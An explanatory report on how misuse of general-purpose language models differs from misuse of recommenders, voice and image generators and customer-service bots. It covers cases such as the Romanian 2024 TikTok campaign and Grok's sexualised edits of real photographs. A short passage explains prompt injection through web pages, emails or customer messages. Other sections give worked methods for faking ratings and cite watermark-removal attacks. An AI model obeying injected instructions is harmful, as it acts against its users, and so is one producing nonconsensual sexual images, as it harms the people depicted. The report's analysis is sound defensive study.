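# How the Risks of General-Purpose Language Models Differ from Those of Narrow AI Applications

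## What makes a language model general-purpose and other AI systems narrow

A general-purpose language model ("language model" for short) is an AI model that learns from a very broad range of text, and often from images and sound, and can then attempt almost any task a person can put into words. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. A narrow application does one kind of job, such as ranking the posts in a feed or imitating a voice. People misuse both kinds of system, and how much the misuse differs depends on what a language model's breadth consists of and where it ends.

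The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes narrow from general-purpose AI by the range of tasks a system performs. Its glossary defines narrow AI as performing one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or playing chess, and general-purpose AI as performing a variety of tasks. Whether a system can handle thousands of tasks or only one depends mostly on how developers train it.

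### Training for one task and training on text

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay. Its developers collect several years of old loans, turn each into a row of numbers, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, and label it "repaid" or "not repaid". An algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the developers test the model on loans they had held back. This is supervised learning, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers build task-specific systems almost exclusively this way. The finished model takes in one row of numbers and outputs one probability. It can't write text, or even predict whether a tenant will pay the rent. Developers usually have to build a new model from scratch for each new task.

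Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of unlabelled text, hiding part of it and having the model predict what is hidden. In most current models the hidden part is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. If it gave probability *p* to the token that really came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training changes the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside its network, to lower the average penalty. This is called self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the text itself. This stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues.

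Predicting the next word is formally a single narrow task, but the training text contains nearly everything that people do in writing. To predict the words of a French sentence that follows its English original, a model has to translate, or do something that works as well as translating. Predicting the last line of a worked physics problem takes some physics. Wang and colleagues leave open whether any of this amounts to grasping meaning, and their argument does not depend on the answer. The model ends up with a single internal representation of words and how they relate, which it can use for tasks nobody trained it to do.

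A pre-trained model is still awkward to use because it continues text, so it may respond to a question with three more questions in the same style. Developers therefore train it further. They show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward outputs that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, they can reward correctness directly. They also train the model to refuse certain requests at this stage. According to Wang and colleagues, further training may improve the model at certain jobs but does not make it narrow, because the model still uses its underlying broad representation.

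The two kinds of system differ in who chooses the task and when. The bank's developers chose the task before training began and built it into the columns, the labels and the form of the output. A language model's user chooses the task after training, by typing a request, and may well choose one the developers never thought of. This makes general models hard to test, and it is one reason Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should target uses rather than models.

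Training a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but others can copy part of its broad ability for far less. One way is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Four kinds of system

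A model by itself is a large file of numbers. People use it through a system, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. If the software around the model also lets it use tools and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, the system is an agent. These other parts matter about as much for misuse as the model does, because they determine who can give the model input and what its output can affect.

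| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who can use it | What it connects to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language model | Any text the user types, and usually images, audio and files | Text of any sort, including program code; from an agent, also actions | Anyone with internet access; if the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them | Sometimes nothing; often the web, a place to run code, and the user's own files or email |
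| Recommender system | Records of what each user watched, liked, bought or blocked, and a pool of items from other people | An ordered selection of existing items | Every user of the platform receives its output, but only the operator can instruct it | The platform's data on behaviour, its content and its advertising |
| Synthesis system (voice, image or video generator) | A written description or script, often with a photograph or voice recording of a real person | New audio, images or video | Anyone with an account, an app or a downloaded model | Usually nothing; the user carries the file elsewhere |
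| Customer-service system | A customer's messages or speech, and the organisation's own documents | Answers, and in some systems actions such as a refund | Any customer, and often anybody who opens the chat window or rings the number | Customer accounts, orders, bookings and payments |

Unlike the other systems discussed here, the recommender takes no instructions from its users. The "For You" feed on the social network X is a convenient example because X published its code in January 2026. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the system collects candidate posts from inside and outside the user's network and scores them based on the user's past interactions. It favours posts likely to prompt a positive response, such as a like, over posts likely to prompt a block. An outsider who wants to manipulate the ranking has to do it indirectly,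 through what accounts post and click.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads both as text. Someone can therefore hide instructions in a web page, an email or a customer's message, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. This attack, called prompt injection, poses little risk when a chatbot isn't connected to other systems, but considerable risk when it can issue refunds.

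### Narrow models and narrow jobs

The four are less separate than they look in the table. Many narrow applications now run on a general-purpose model, so "narrow" can describe the model itself or only its job. An old-fashioned chatbot that matches each question to one of two hundred stored answers is narrow in both senses. A company can also put its name on a chatbot that runs on another company's language model, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of how developers deploy these models. Such a chatbot is narrow only in its job, because the model it runs on is general-purpose.

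Developers were already building narrow applications on general-purpose models in 2023. That year, Maham and Küspert's *Governing General Purpose AI* described these models as the building block of potentially thousands of single-purpose systems, and cited a market survey that listed over 800 such applications in July, up from 300 in January. Maham and Küspert worried that, because an application keeps much of the structure of its underlying model, a flaw in one model could appear in thousands of products whose makers cannot repair it.

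Applications vary a lot in how much they inherit from a general-purpose model, as recommender systems show. X's feed uses a transformer, the standard design of today's language models, which its engineers ported from the Grok-1 language model, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Copying the design carries over nothing that Grok learned from text, and the feed model predicts only engagement. At YouTube, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, started with pre-trained language models. They gave each video a code that the model can handle much like a word, continued the training on data from their own domain, and then fine-tuned the model to produce the codes of videos that suit a given user. The resulting model retrieved videos substantially better than a heavily optimised production system, but its output is still a choice of videos.

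The risk of misuse therefore probably depends less on whether a system was built from a general-purpose model than on whether outsiders can still use the model's general abilities. YouTube viewers cannot type requests into the recommender, but customers can type them into a service chatbot, which is often kept on its subject by little more than written instructions and a filter. Such restrictions fail more easily than limits that exist because the system lacks an ability.

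Good authorities do not count all synthesis systems as narrow. Bengio and colleagues list image and video generators among the types of general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasons that such output is flexible enough to serve many distinct tasks. The rule has exceptions for models without real generality. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as examples, and the trade outlet PYMNTS reported that models trained only to generate speech from text are also excluded.

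That is a reasonable way to assign legal duties. For comparing misuse, it is more useful to group voice, image and video generators as narrow, because each makes one kind of output. An image generator can depict almost anything, but it cannot write malicious software or hold a conversation with a victim. This grouping is a convenience, and it fits less well as developers increasingly build image and voice generation into their language models.

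### Misuse, and how to add up harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Using a chatbot to write scam emails is malicious use, while a chatbot that invents a fact and misleads an honest user has malfunctioned. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from wide adoption and don't require malicious intent or a malfunction. (The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.) Maham and Küspert had proposed nearly the same categories in 2023, with "unreliability" in place of malfunction, and warned that the categories overlap. Prompt injection, for example, exploits a malfunction, but it belongs with misuse because the attacker intends the harm.

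The comparison of the four systems is mainly about misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a system to cause harm. Many abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a defender and an attacker may both ask how a piece of malicious software works. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse, such as a refusal by the model, a filter, an identity check or the closing of an account.

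Two systems can differ in the range of their misuse (how many kinds of harm they can be used for) and in its severity (the damage one successful misuse does in money, injury, deaths or loss of rights). A fair assessment of either must also consider uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the system than with the tools they would have had anyway. A chatbot that repeats the first page of a web search gives almost no uplift. Uplift depends heavily on the baseline. The same new model can look much less alarming when researchers compare it with a world where attackers already have last year's models than when they compare it with a world without AI.

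A simple formula ties these together:

expected harm = Σₖ (Nₖ × pₖ × Dₖ)

Here *k* indexes the kinds of harm, Nₖ is the number of attempts in a year, pₖ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and Dₖ is the average damage from a success. Risk analysts in other industries have long used this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the same product to AI one scenario at a time, against a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. It also splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. The paper does not claim that the method suits diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market, but this matters little for an analysis of misuse.

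Because the terms multiply, modest increases in each can greatly increase the expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 fraudsters each try ten times a year, succeed 2% of the time and take $5,000 from each victim. The expected annual loss is $100,000. A tool that raises all four numbers by half increases it to about $506,000.

Generality could change every part of the formula. Most directly, a system that can attempt more kinds of task can contribute to more kinds of harm, which adds more values of *k* to the sum. The number of attempts may rise because people already have the tool on their phones and don't need to look for a specialised one. The chance of success may rise because most serious misuse takes several steps, and a narrow tool typically helps with only one of them. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the whole attack succeeds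 about 3% of the time. Raising one step's chance to 90% increases that to about 6%, while raising all five to 90% increases it to 59%. Damage per success can also grow if the help lets attackers reach richer or better-defended victims.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on these terms from cybercrime. It models nine types of attack and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the best AI of the time raised the expected harm above the baseline. All four terms contributed, none dominated, and neither weak nor skilled attackers consistently gained more. These results rest on judgements, not counts of real attacks. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one scenario, and language models playing the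 part of experts supplied the estimates used at scale. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and AI has improved a great deal since. The results do support the weaker claim that AI can increase every term at once.

A narrow system can do more harm in total than a general one, because it may be very good at its one task, and many small harms can add up to less than one large harm. A voice cloner that copies a daughter's voice from a short recording probably helps a telephone fraudster more than any amount of well-written text, and a recommender on a large platform can put a single harmful post in front of millions of people.

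## How recommender systems are misused

People can misuse a recommender system by tampering with its record of what users did or by changing the rule that turns that record into a ranking.

### From clicks to a ranking

A platform logs its users' clicks, likes, ratings, comments, blocks and seconds of viewing. A model trained on these logs estimates how a given user would respond to each candidate item, and a formula combines the estimates into one score per item. Platforms mostly choose the items they expect to bring views, clicks, watch time and other engagement, as Stray, Baker and colleagues explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

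Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform counts a like as 1 point, a reply as 10 and a block as −50. For a friend's holiday photograph, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and no chance of a block, so the expected score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. For an angry political post, it predicts 5%, 4% and 0.2%, so the score is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35 and the post appears first. If the operator cuts the value of a reply to 1 point without changing anything else, the photograph scores 0.105 and the political post −0.01, so the photograph appears first.

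The user's response then goes back into the log. An item that attracts early attention gets more exposure, which brings it more attention. A false signal at the start can therefore have effects long after the sender has stopped.

### The operator

The operator of a recommender system controls what the system recommends, and so can misuse it without breaking into anything. Small decisions by the operator can change what a whole country reads. Facebook, for example, explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news in 2021. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates the effects of three changes to the feed and describes a shift in the political share of posts that was "immediate, massive, and sustained".

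Whether such a change counts as misuse depends on intent, and most complaints are about operators who pursue engagement and tolerate the harm. In February 2026, the European Commission took this view of TikTok in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It named the "highly personalised recommender system" alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, and its preliminary finding was that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm to users' wellbeing. Such a failure is closer to negligence than to a deliberate attack.

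An owner who secretly promoted one party would be a clearer case of misuse, but outsiders would struggle to prove it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership. It also cites an earlier study that found a right-wing tilt in the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, well before Musk bought the company. The tilt alone therefore doesn't show that anyone intended it.

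### Fake ratings and fake users

For outsiders, who can only supply false behaviour, the easiest target is a plain average. An item with 9 ratings averaging 3.0 has 27 stars in total. Six false fives add 30 stars, and the average becomes 57/15 = 3.8. In general, raising an item with *n* ratings from an average of *a* to a target of *t* takes

*n*(*t* − *a*) / (5 − *t*)

false five-star ratings. An item with 900 ratings would need 600 of them for the same rise, so new and obscure items are the cheapest to push. An operator can blunt the attack by starting every item with some imaginary ratings at the site's overall average. With 20 imaginary threes, the six fives raise the score only from 3.0 to about 3.3. The price is that an excellent new item also climbs more slowly.

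Many recommenders do not give everyone the same average. They compare users with one another and predict a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar histories, a method called collaborative filtering. A common version is:

predicted rating = the user's own average + Σ(similarity × deviation) / Σ similarity

The system predicts a user's rating of an item by taking the user's average rating and adding the average deviation of similar users who rated the item, weighted by similarity. A deviation is how far a user's rating of the item is above or below that user's own average. If Ana's average is 3.0 and four real users, all equally similar to her, rated a film one star below their own averages, the system predicts 2.0 for Ana. Adding six fake accounts that have rated only this film doesn't change the prediction, because they share no rated items with Ana and so have zero similarity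 to her.

The attacker therefore has to give each fake user a plausible rating history, for instance by rating popular films roughly as most people do. If each of the six fake users has an average rating of 3.5 and counts as much as each of the four real users, a rating of 5 from a fake user is 1.5 above their average. Ana's predicted rating then rises to 3.0 + (4 × −1 + 6 × 1.5)/10 = 3.5.

Manipulating a recommender system with fake accounts takes more work than skewing an average rating, but it lets an attacker target a particular audience. For example, fake accounts can copy the tastes of horror fans so that the system recommends a film mainly to them. If the system compares items instead of users ("people who watched this also watched"), fake accounts can view the target item together with a popular one until the system links the two.

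Platforms detect fake profiles by looking for signs of mass production. Fake profiles tend to agree with one another more than real people do, and to differ from the consensus mainly on the item they are promoting. They may also have similar creation dates, post in bursts or share an internet address. None of these signs is conclusive, because a group of real fans may also post at the same time, so platforms combine several signs and then remove or discount whole clusters of accounts. Attackers respond by keeping accounts for years before using them, giving each its own address, and recruiting real people.

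### The Romanian election of 2024

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate few voters had heard of, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Manufactured Support*. Four weeks earlier, polls had put him below 1%. He had declared no campaign budget and campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which had nearly 9 million users in a country of 19 million.

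The fullest step-by-step account is *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) by VIGINUM, the French state service that watches for foreign digital interference. The report draws mostly on declassified Romanian documents, TikTok's reports and press investigations.

Organisers handed out ready-made videos through Telegram groups and Discord channels, some created as early as September 2022. They told members to edit the videos before posting, because TikTok does not promote unaltered copies. They also told members to praise Georgescu, using particular hashtags and emoji, in comments on popular posts, especially those of rival candidates.

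About two weeks before the vote, a network of nearly 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts suddenly became very active, according to Romanian intelligence. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 and had done very little until 11 November. The accounts connected from separate internet addresses, which made them hard to link.

More than a hundred influencers, with over 8 million followers between them, accepted money through a Romanian marketing platform, FameUp, to encourage people to vote. An influencer with 20,000 followers earned about 390 lei (€78). Their script described an ideal candidate without naming one. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with the name of one candidate, Georgescu, so the influencers had unknowingly given him an audience. According to the Romanian interior ministry, the campaign's videos and hashtags reached ninth place in TikTok's worldwide trends.

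Influencers who openly backed Georgescu also received money. One Romanian, Bogdan Peschir, gave them at least $381,000 through TikTok's donation feature in the month before the vote.

The recommender treated all this activity as a growing trend, and VIGINUM concluded that it showed Georgescu's videos to people who normally watched other subjects. Followers and views on his account tripled between 10 and 24 November. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) put his total at 1.4 billion views. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

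There is strong evidence of coordination, but weaker evidence about who was behind it. TikTok reported a network of 27,199 fake accounts, but said the network mainly promoted a political party, the AUR, and Georgescu "to a lesser extent". The company also told the authorities about "coordinated volunteers", so some of the apparent fakes may have been real supporters following instructions. Romanian officials suggested that a foreign state was involved, but VIGINUM noted in February 2025 that it was still unclear who had ordered the operation. One lead was FA Agency, a supposedly South African firm that offered influencers €1,000 per video. *Le Monde* found that it was a front for a company that markets online casinos.

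Investigators know even less about the effect on votes. The investigative outlet VSquare pointed out that neither the court's decision nor the intelligence report addressed how the operation affected TikTok's algorithm or the voting. The court based its decision on its finding that irregularities had violated equality between the candidates. VIGINUM wrote that extra visibility alone cannot explain a vote.

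The European Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Thirteen months later, it was still collecting facts, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). In July 2026, after 600 complaints, Romanian prosecutors opened a criminal case about the annulment of the elections, as Marin (2026) reported in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*.

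In November 2026 the AUR published its own report on the annulment. The president's office replied that the report "brings no new arguments to the legal debate" (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). President Nicușor Dan added that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for the decision (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*).

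Even if the campaign changed few votes, the country annulled its election because of it. Manipulation can do great damage through the response it provokes, so its severity is hard to measure only by how many people it persuades.

### What ranking does to opinion

Nobody can rerun the Romanian vote without manipulated feeds, but researchers have changed people's feeds in randomized experiments and measured the effect on their views.

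The largest early test took place around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). For three months, some saw posts in reverse chronological order while the rest kept the usual algorithm. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not detectably change.

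However, Meta was changing the comparison feed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, some to suppress unreliable news. In a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over an overlapping period. The study may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less untrustworthy news than usual.

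*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a later experiment on X that changed people's exposure to only one kind of content, posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. During the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension, and a language model identified these posts. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts down for some people and adding more of them for others. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the details.

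Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group). Still, the experiment that increased exposure is the closest of these to an outside attack, because it added only about 11 posts per person per day.

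Gauthier and colleagues tested X's feed algorithm without the company's help in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

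The results may differ partly because switching an algorithm off does not undo all the effects of switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues found that people new to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. Anyone who later returns to a chronological feed still sees the accounts they started following. Most people in the 2020 study had presumably used the algorithm for years, so removing it for three months came too late to undo such choices. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the 24% of X users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

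The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts, and some of the effects may cancel out. Facebook users who were given one in 2020 saw more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones. Piccardi and colleagues varied only the exposure to hostile posts, and measured feelings those posts were likely to affect. Views on a current event probably also shift more easily than party loyalty.

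Some of the disagreement is only about what to call a small effect. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) argued that "no effect" in the 2020 studies should be read as no effect larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues later tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, and reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The 2020 experiments could easily have missed an effect of that size. Surveys of individuals can also miss changes in who talks to whom. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed made the debate as a whole less segregated, although measures of individuals had shown no effect.

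### Few kinds of harm, very many people

Effects this small matter because they reach so many people. If opinion on a question follows a bell curve and splits evenly, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations moves about 1.2 people in every hundred across the midpoint, and a shift of 0.12 moves nearly five. On a platform with 10 million users, that is roughly 120,000 or 480,000 people. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that the American results hold for a whole national audience, but they show why a single change an operator makes to a formula can outweigh a great deal of one-to-one persuasion.

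A recommender only selects existing items, so it can be misused in few ways. People can use it to promote an item, such as a political video or a scam advertisement, to hide one, or to keep somebody watching. It cannot write malicious code or argue with a doubtful voter, as a chatbot can. Its suggestions may reveal private facts about a user, but it cannot search for more. Outsiders have less power than the operator, because they need thousands of believable accounts to achieve what the operator can do by changing one setting.

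Language models are making those accounts easier to run. EPDE (2026), a European election-monitoring network, cites an April 2026 report in which a NATO research centre named its main concern about online manipulation as artificial amplification through customised systems built on models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can word every comment differently, so platforms can no longer rely on repeated text to find linked accounts.

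## How voice, image and video generators are misused

People misuse voice, image and video generators mostly to depict real people saying or doing things they never said or did. These generators make new material, whereas a recommender system can only spread material that somebody has already made.

### Copying a voice or a face

A voice-cloning system learns from transcribed recordings of thousands of speakers. A common design has three parts. The first turns a sample of someone's speech into a few hundred numbers that describe the voice. The second uses those numbers and a script to predict how that person would sound reading it. The third converts the prediction into a sound wave. Nobody has to retrain the system for a new voice, so a short sample is enough.

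Some newer systems work more like language models. They cut sound into tokens, treat the voice sample as the opening of a recording, and continue it in the same voice with new words. VALL-E, a system of this type that Microsoft researchers described in 2023, can do this with only three seconds of speech. Other tools change a speaker's voice into someone else's during a call.

Most image generators use a method called diffusion. During training, the developers mix each picture with random noise:

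xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises, so the picture gradually disappears. A network receives the noisy picture, the step number and a caption, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and gives the network the user's prompt in place of the caption. It then repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise. Video generators do much the same for many frames at once.

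To edit a photograph, the system also gives the network the original and regenerates the parts the user wants changed. If someone asks it to remove a woman's clothes, it keeps her face and generates a body like those in its training data. The image contains no information about her real body, but a viewer may not know that.

Users can also adapt a generator to depict a specific person. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed, describes small add-on files that do this after training on a few dozen pictures (*Harm without limits*, 2026). The files run offline on ordinary computers and are easy to share, so removing one from a website doesn't remove the copies.

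An abuser therefore needs very little source material, and most people have already published enough. How much more the abuser has to do after generating the file depends on the kind of misuse.

| Misuse | What the abuser supplies | What remains to be done | Must anyone believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by impersonation | A voice recording or photograph, and a script | Reach a victim, keep up the story, collect the money | Yes |
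| Political impersonation | Public recordings of a politician, and a script | Distribute it to voters, usually at a well-chosen time | Usually |
| Sexual images of an adult without consent | A photograph and a short prompt | Post or send it, or threaten to | No |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | A prompt, and sometimes photographs of a real child | Often nothing | No |

### Impersonation, and whether people notice

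Even with a perfect clone of a company director's voice, a fraudster still has to choose which employee to ring, answer awkward questions and open a bank account for the proceeds, or find other tools to do so. Advertising removes some of this work. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes adverts on Facebook and Instagram in which AI-generated or manipulated public figures appear to have profited from an investment. People who click typically land on a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details. The Commission refers to millions of scam adverts and billions of views in the EU, though these figures cover scam adverts of every kind.

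Political impersonation has caused alarm but has so far had little measured effect. Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it. In October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election a few days before the vote. Biden and Connolly both won. Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the fakes, and a fake on the eve of a close election could matter more.

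These schemes depend on people failing to notice the fake, and experiments suggest that they often do. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a clone and a real recording were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and only 62% of real voices to be human, so they could barely tell the two apart.

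Without training, people often mistake AI-generated faces for real ones. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Participants with ordinary abilities correctly identified 31% of the fake faces, well below chance. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, identified 41%. Other groups first had about five minutes of training on typical flaws, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. In those groups, participants with ordinary abilities identified 51% of the fakes and super-recognisers 64%.

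The training helps, but probably not for long, because it teaches people to spot the mistakes of one generation of software. The faces came from StyleGAN3, a generator from 2021. Participants in such experiments also know that some items are fake, whereas someone who hears a relative's frightened voice on the phone has no such warning. That person can still hang up and call the relative back on a known number, which works however good the clone is.

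### Marks and detectors

Software might be able to identify synthetic material when people can't. One approach is to mark the material when it is generated. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file, stating which tool produced it. It is hard to forge but easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound, which a matching detector can find even after some compression or cropping.

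EU law now requires providers to add machine-readable marks of this kind to synthetic content, and since 2 December 2026 the duty has also covered systems that were on the market before August (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

Watermarks can be removed from generated images. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested an attack on seven image-watermarking schemes. The attack needed no knowledge of the scheme or access to its detector, and it cut the detection rate of even the most resistant scheme to 43%. People who run a downloaded generator can often simply switch the watermarking off. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that an image is real, although the presence of one is good evidence that it is synthetic.

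The other approach is to look for traces that generators leave by accident. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024 for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test set with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. On a standard measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine files, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones, but worse than human forensic analysts.

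When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank screens 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice, and that its detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine callers. It raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. The bank could reasonably respond to an alarm by asking one more security question, but blocking the account would be hard to justify.

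### Grok and the photographs on X

Detecting fakes offers much less protection against sexual images, which humiliate the people they show even when every viewer knows they are fake. In the winter of 2025–26, X's own chatbot was posting such images on the platform, so viewers could tell they were fake without a detector.

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. On 29 December 2025, according to the news aggregator Newswav, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs. Users could apply requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes" to pictures of real people they found online, SpaceDaily reported. The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reported that some targets were influencers and actresses, while others seemed to be ordinary users. People also altered school photographs.

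The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the first eleven days. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the sample, and staff checked every image of a child by hand, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. The model scored 95% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at roughly 190 a minute.

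Sampling error is small for the total, about 30,000 images either way. It is larger relative to the estimate for images of children, because CCDH found only 101 in its sample. CCDH estimated 23,000 overall, but sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, according to a *Times* article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). That definition would include an invented person in a bikini or an adult who had asked for the edit, so the 3 million figure is not a count of victims.

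Other estimates differ, partly because they measured different things. The *Times* ran two AI models over 525,000 images posted in the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and estimated a total of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% and someone who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. Unlike CCDH's figure, the 2% included images that were not sexual. By all three estimates, sexualised images were a large part of what people used the feature for.

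xAI and X responded in stages. On 9 January they restricted the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could abuse it without preventing any particular abuse. On 14 January they added technical limits on edits that undress people. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still do it, and that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X the next day. Reuters also found Grok still making sexualised images when users stated that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

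Several countries banned Grok, at least for a time. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a case on 12 January and reports its progress in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By October, Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, but it had still not decided whether X broke the law over the images. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

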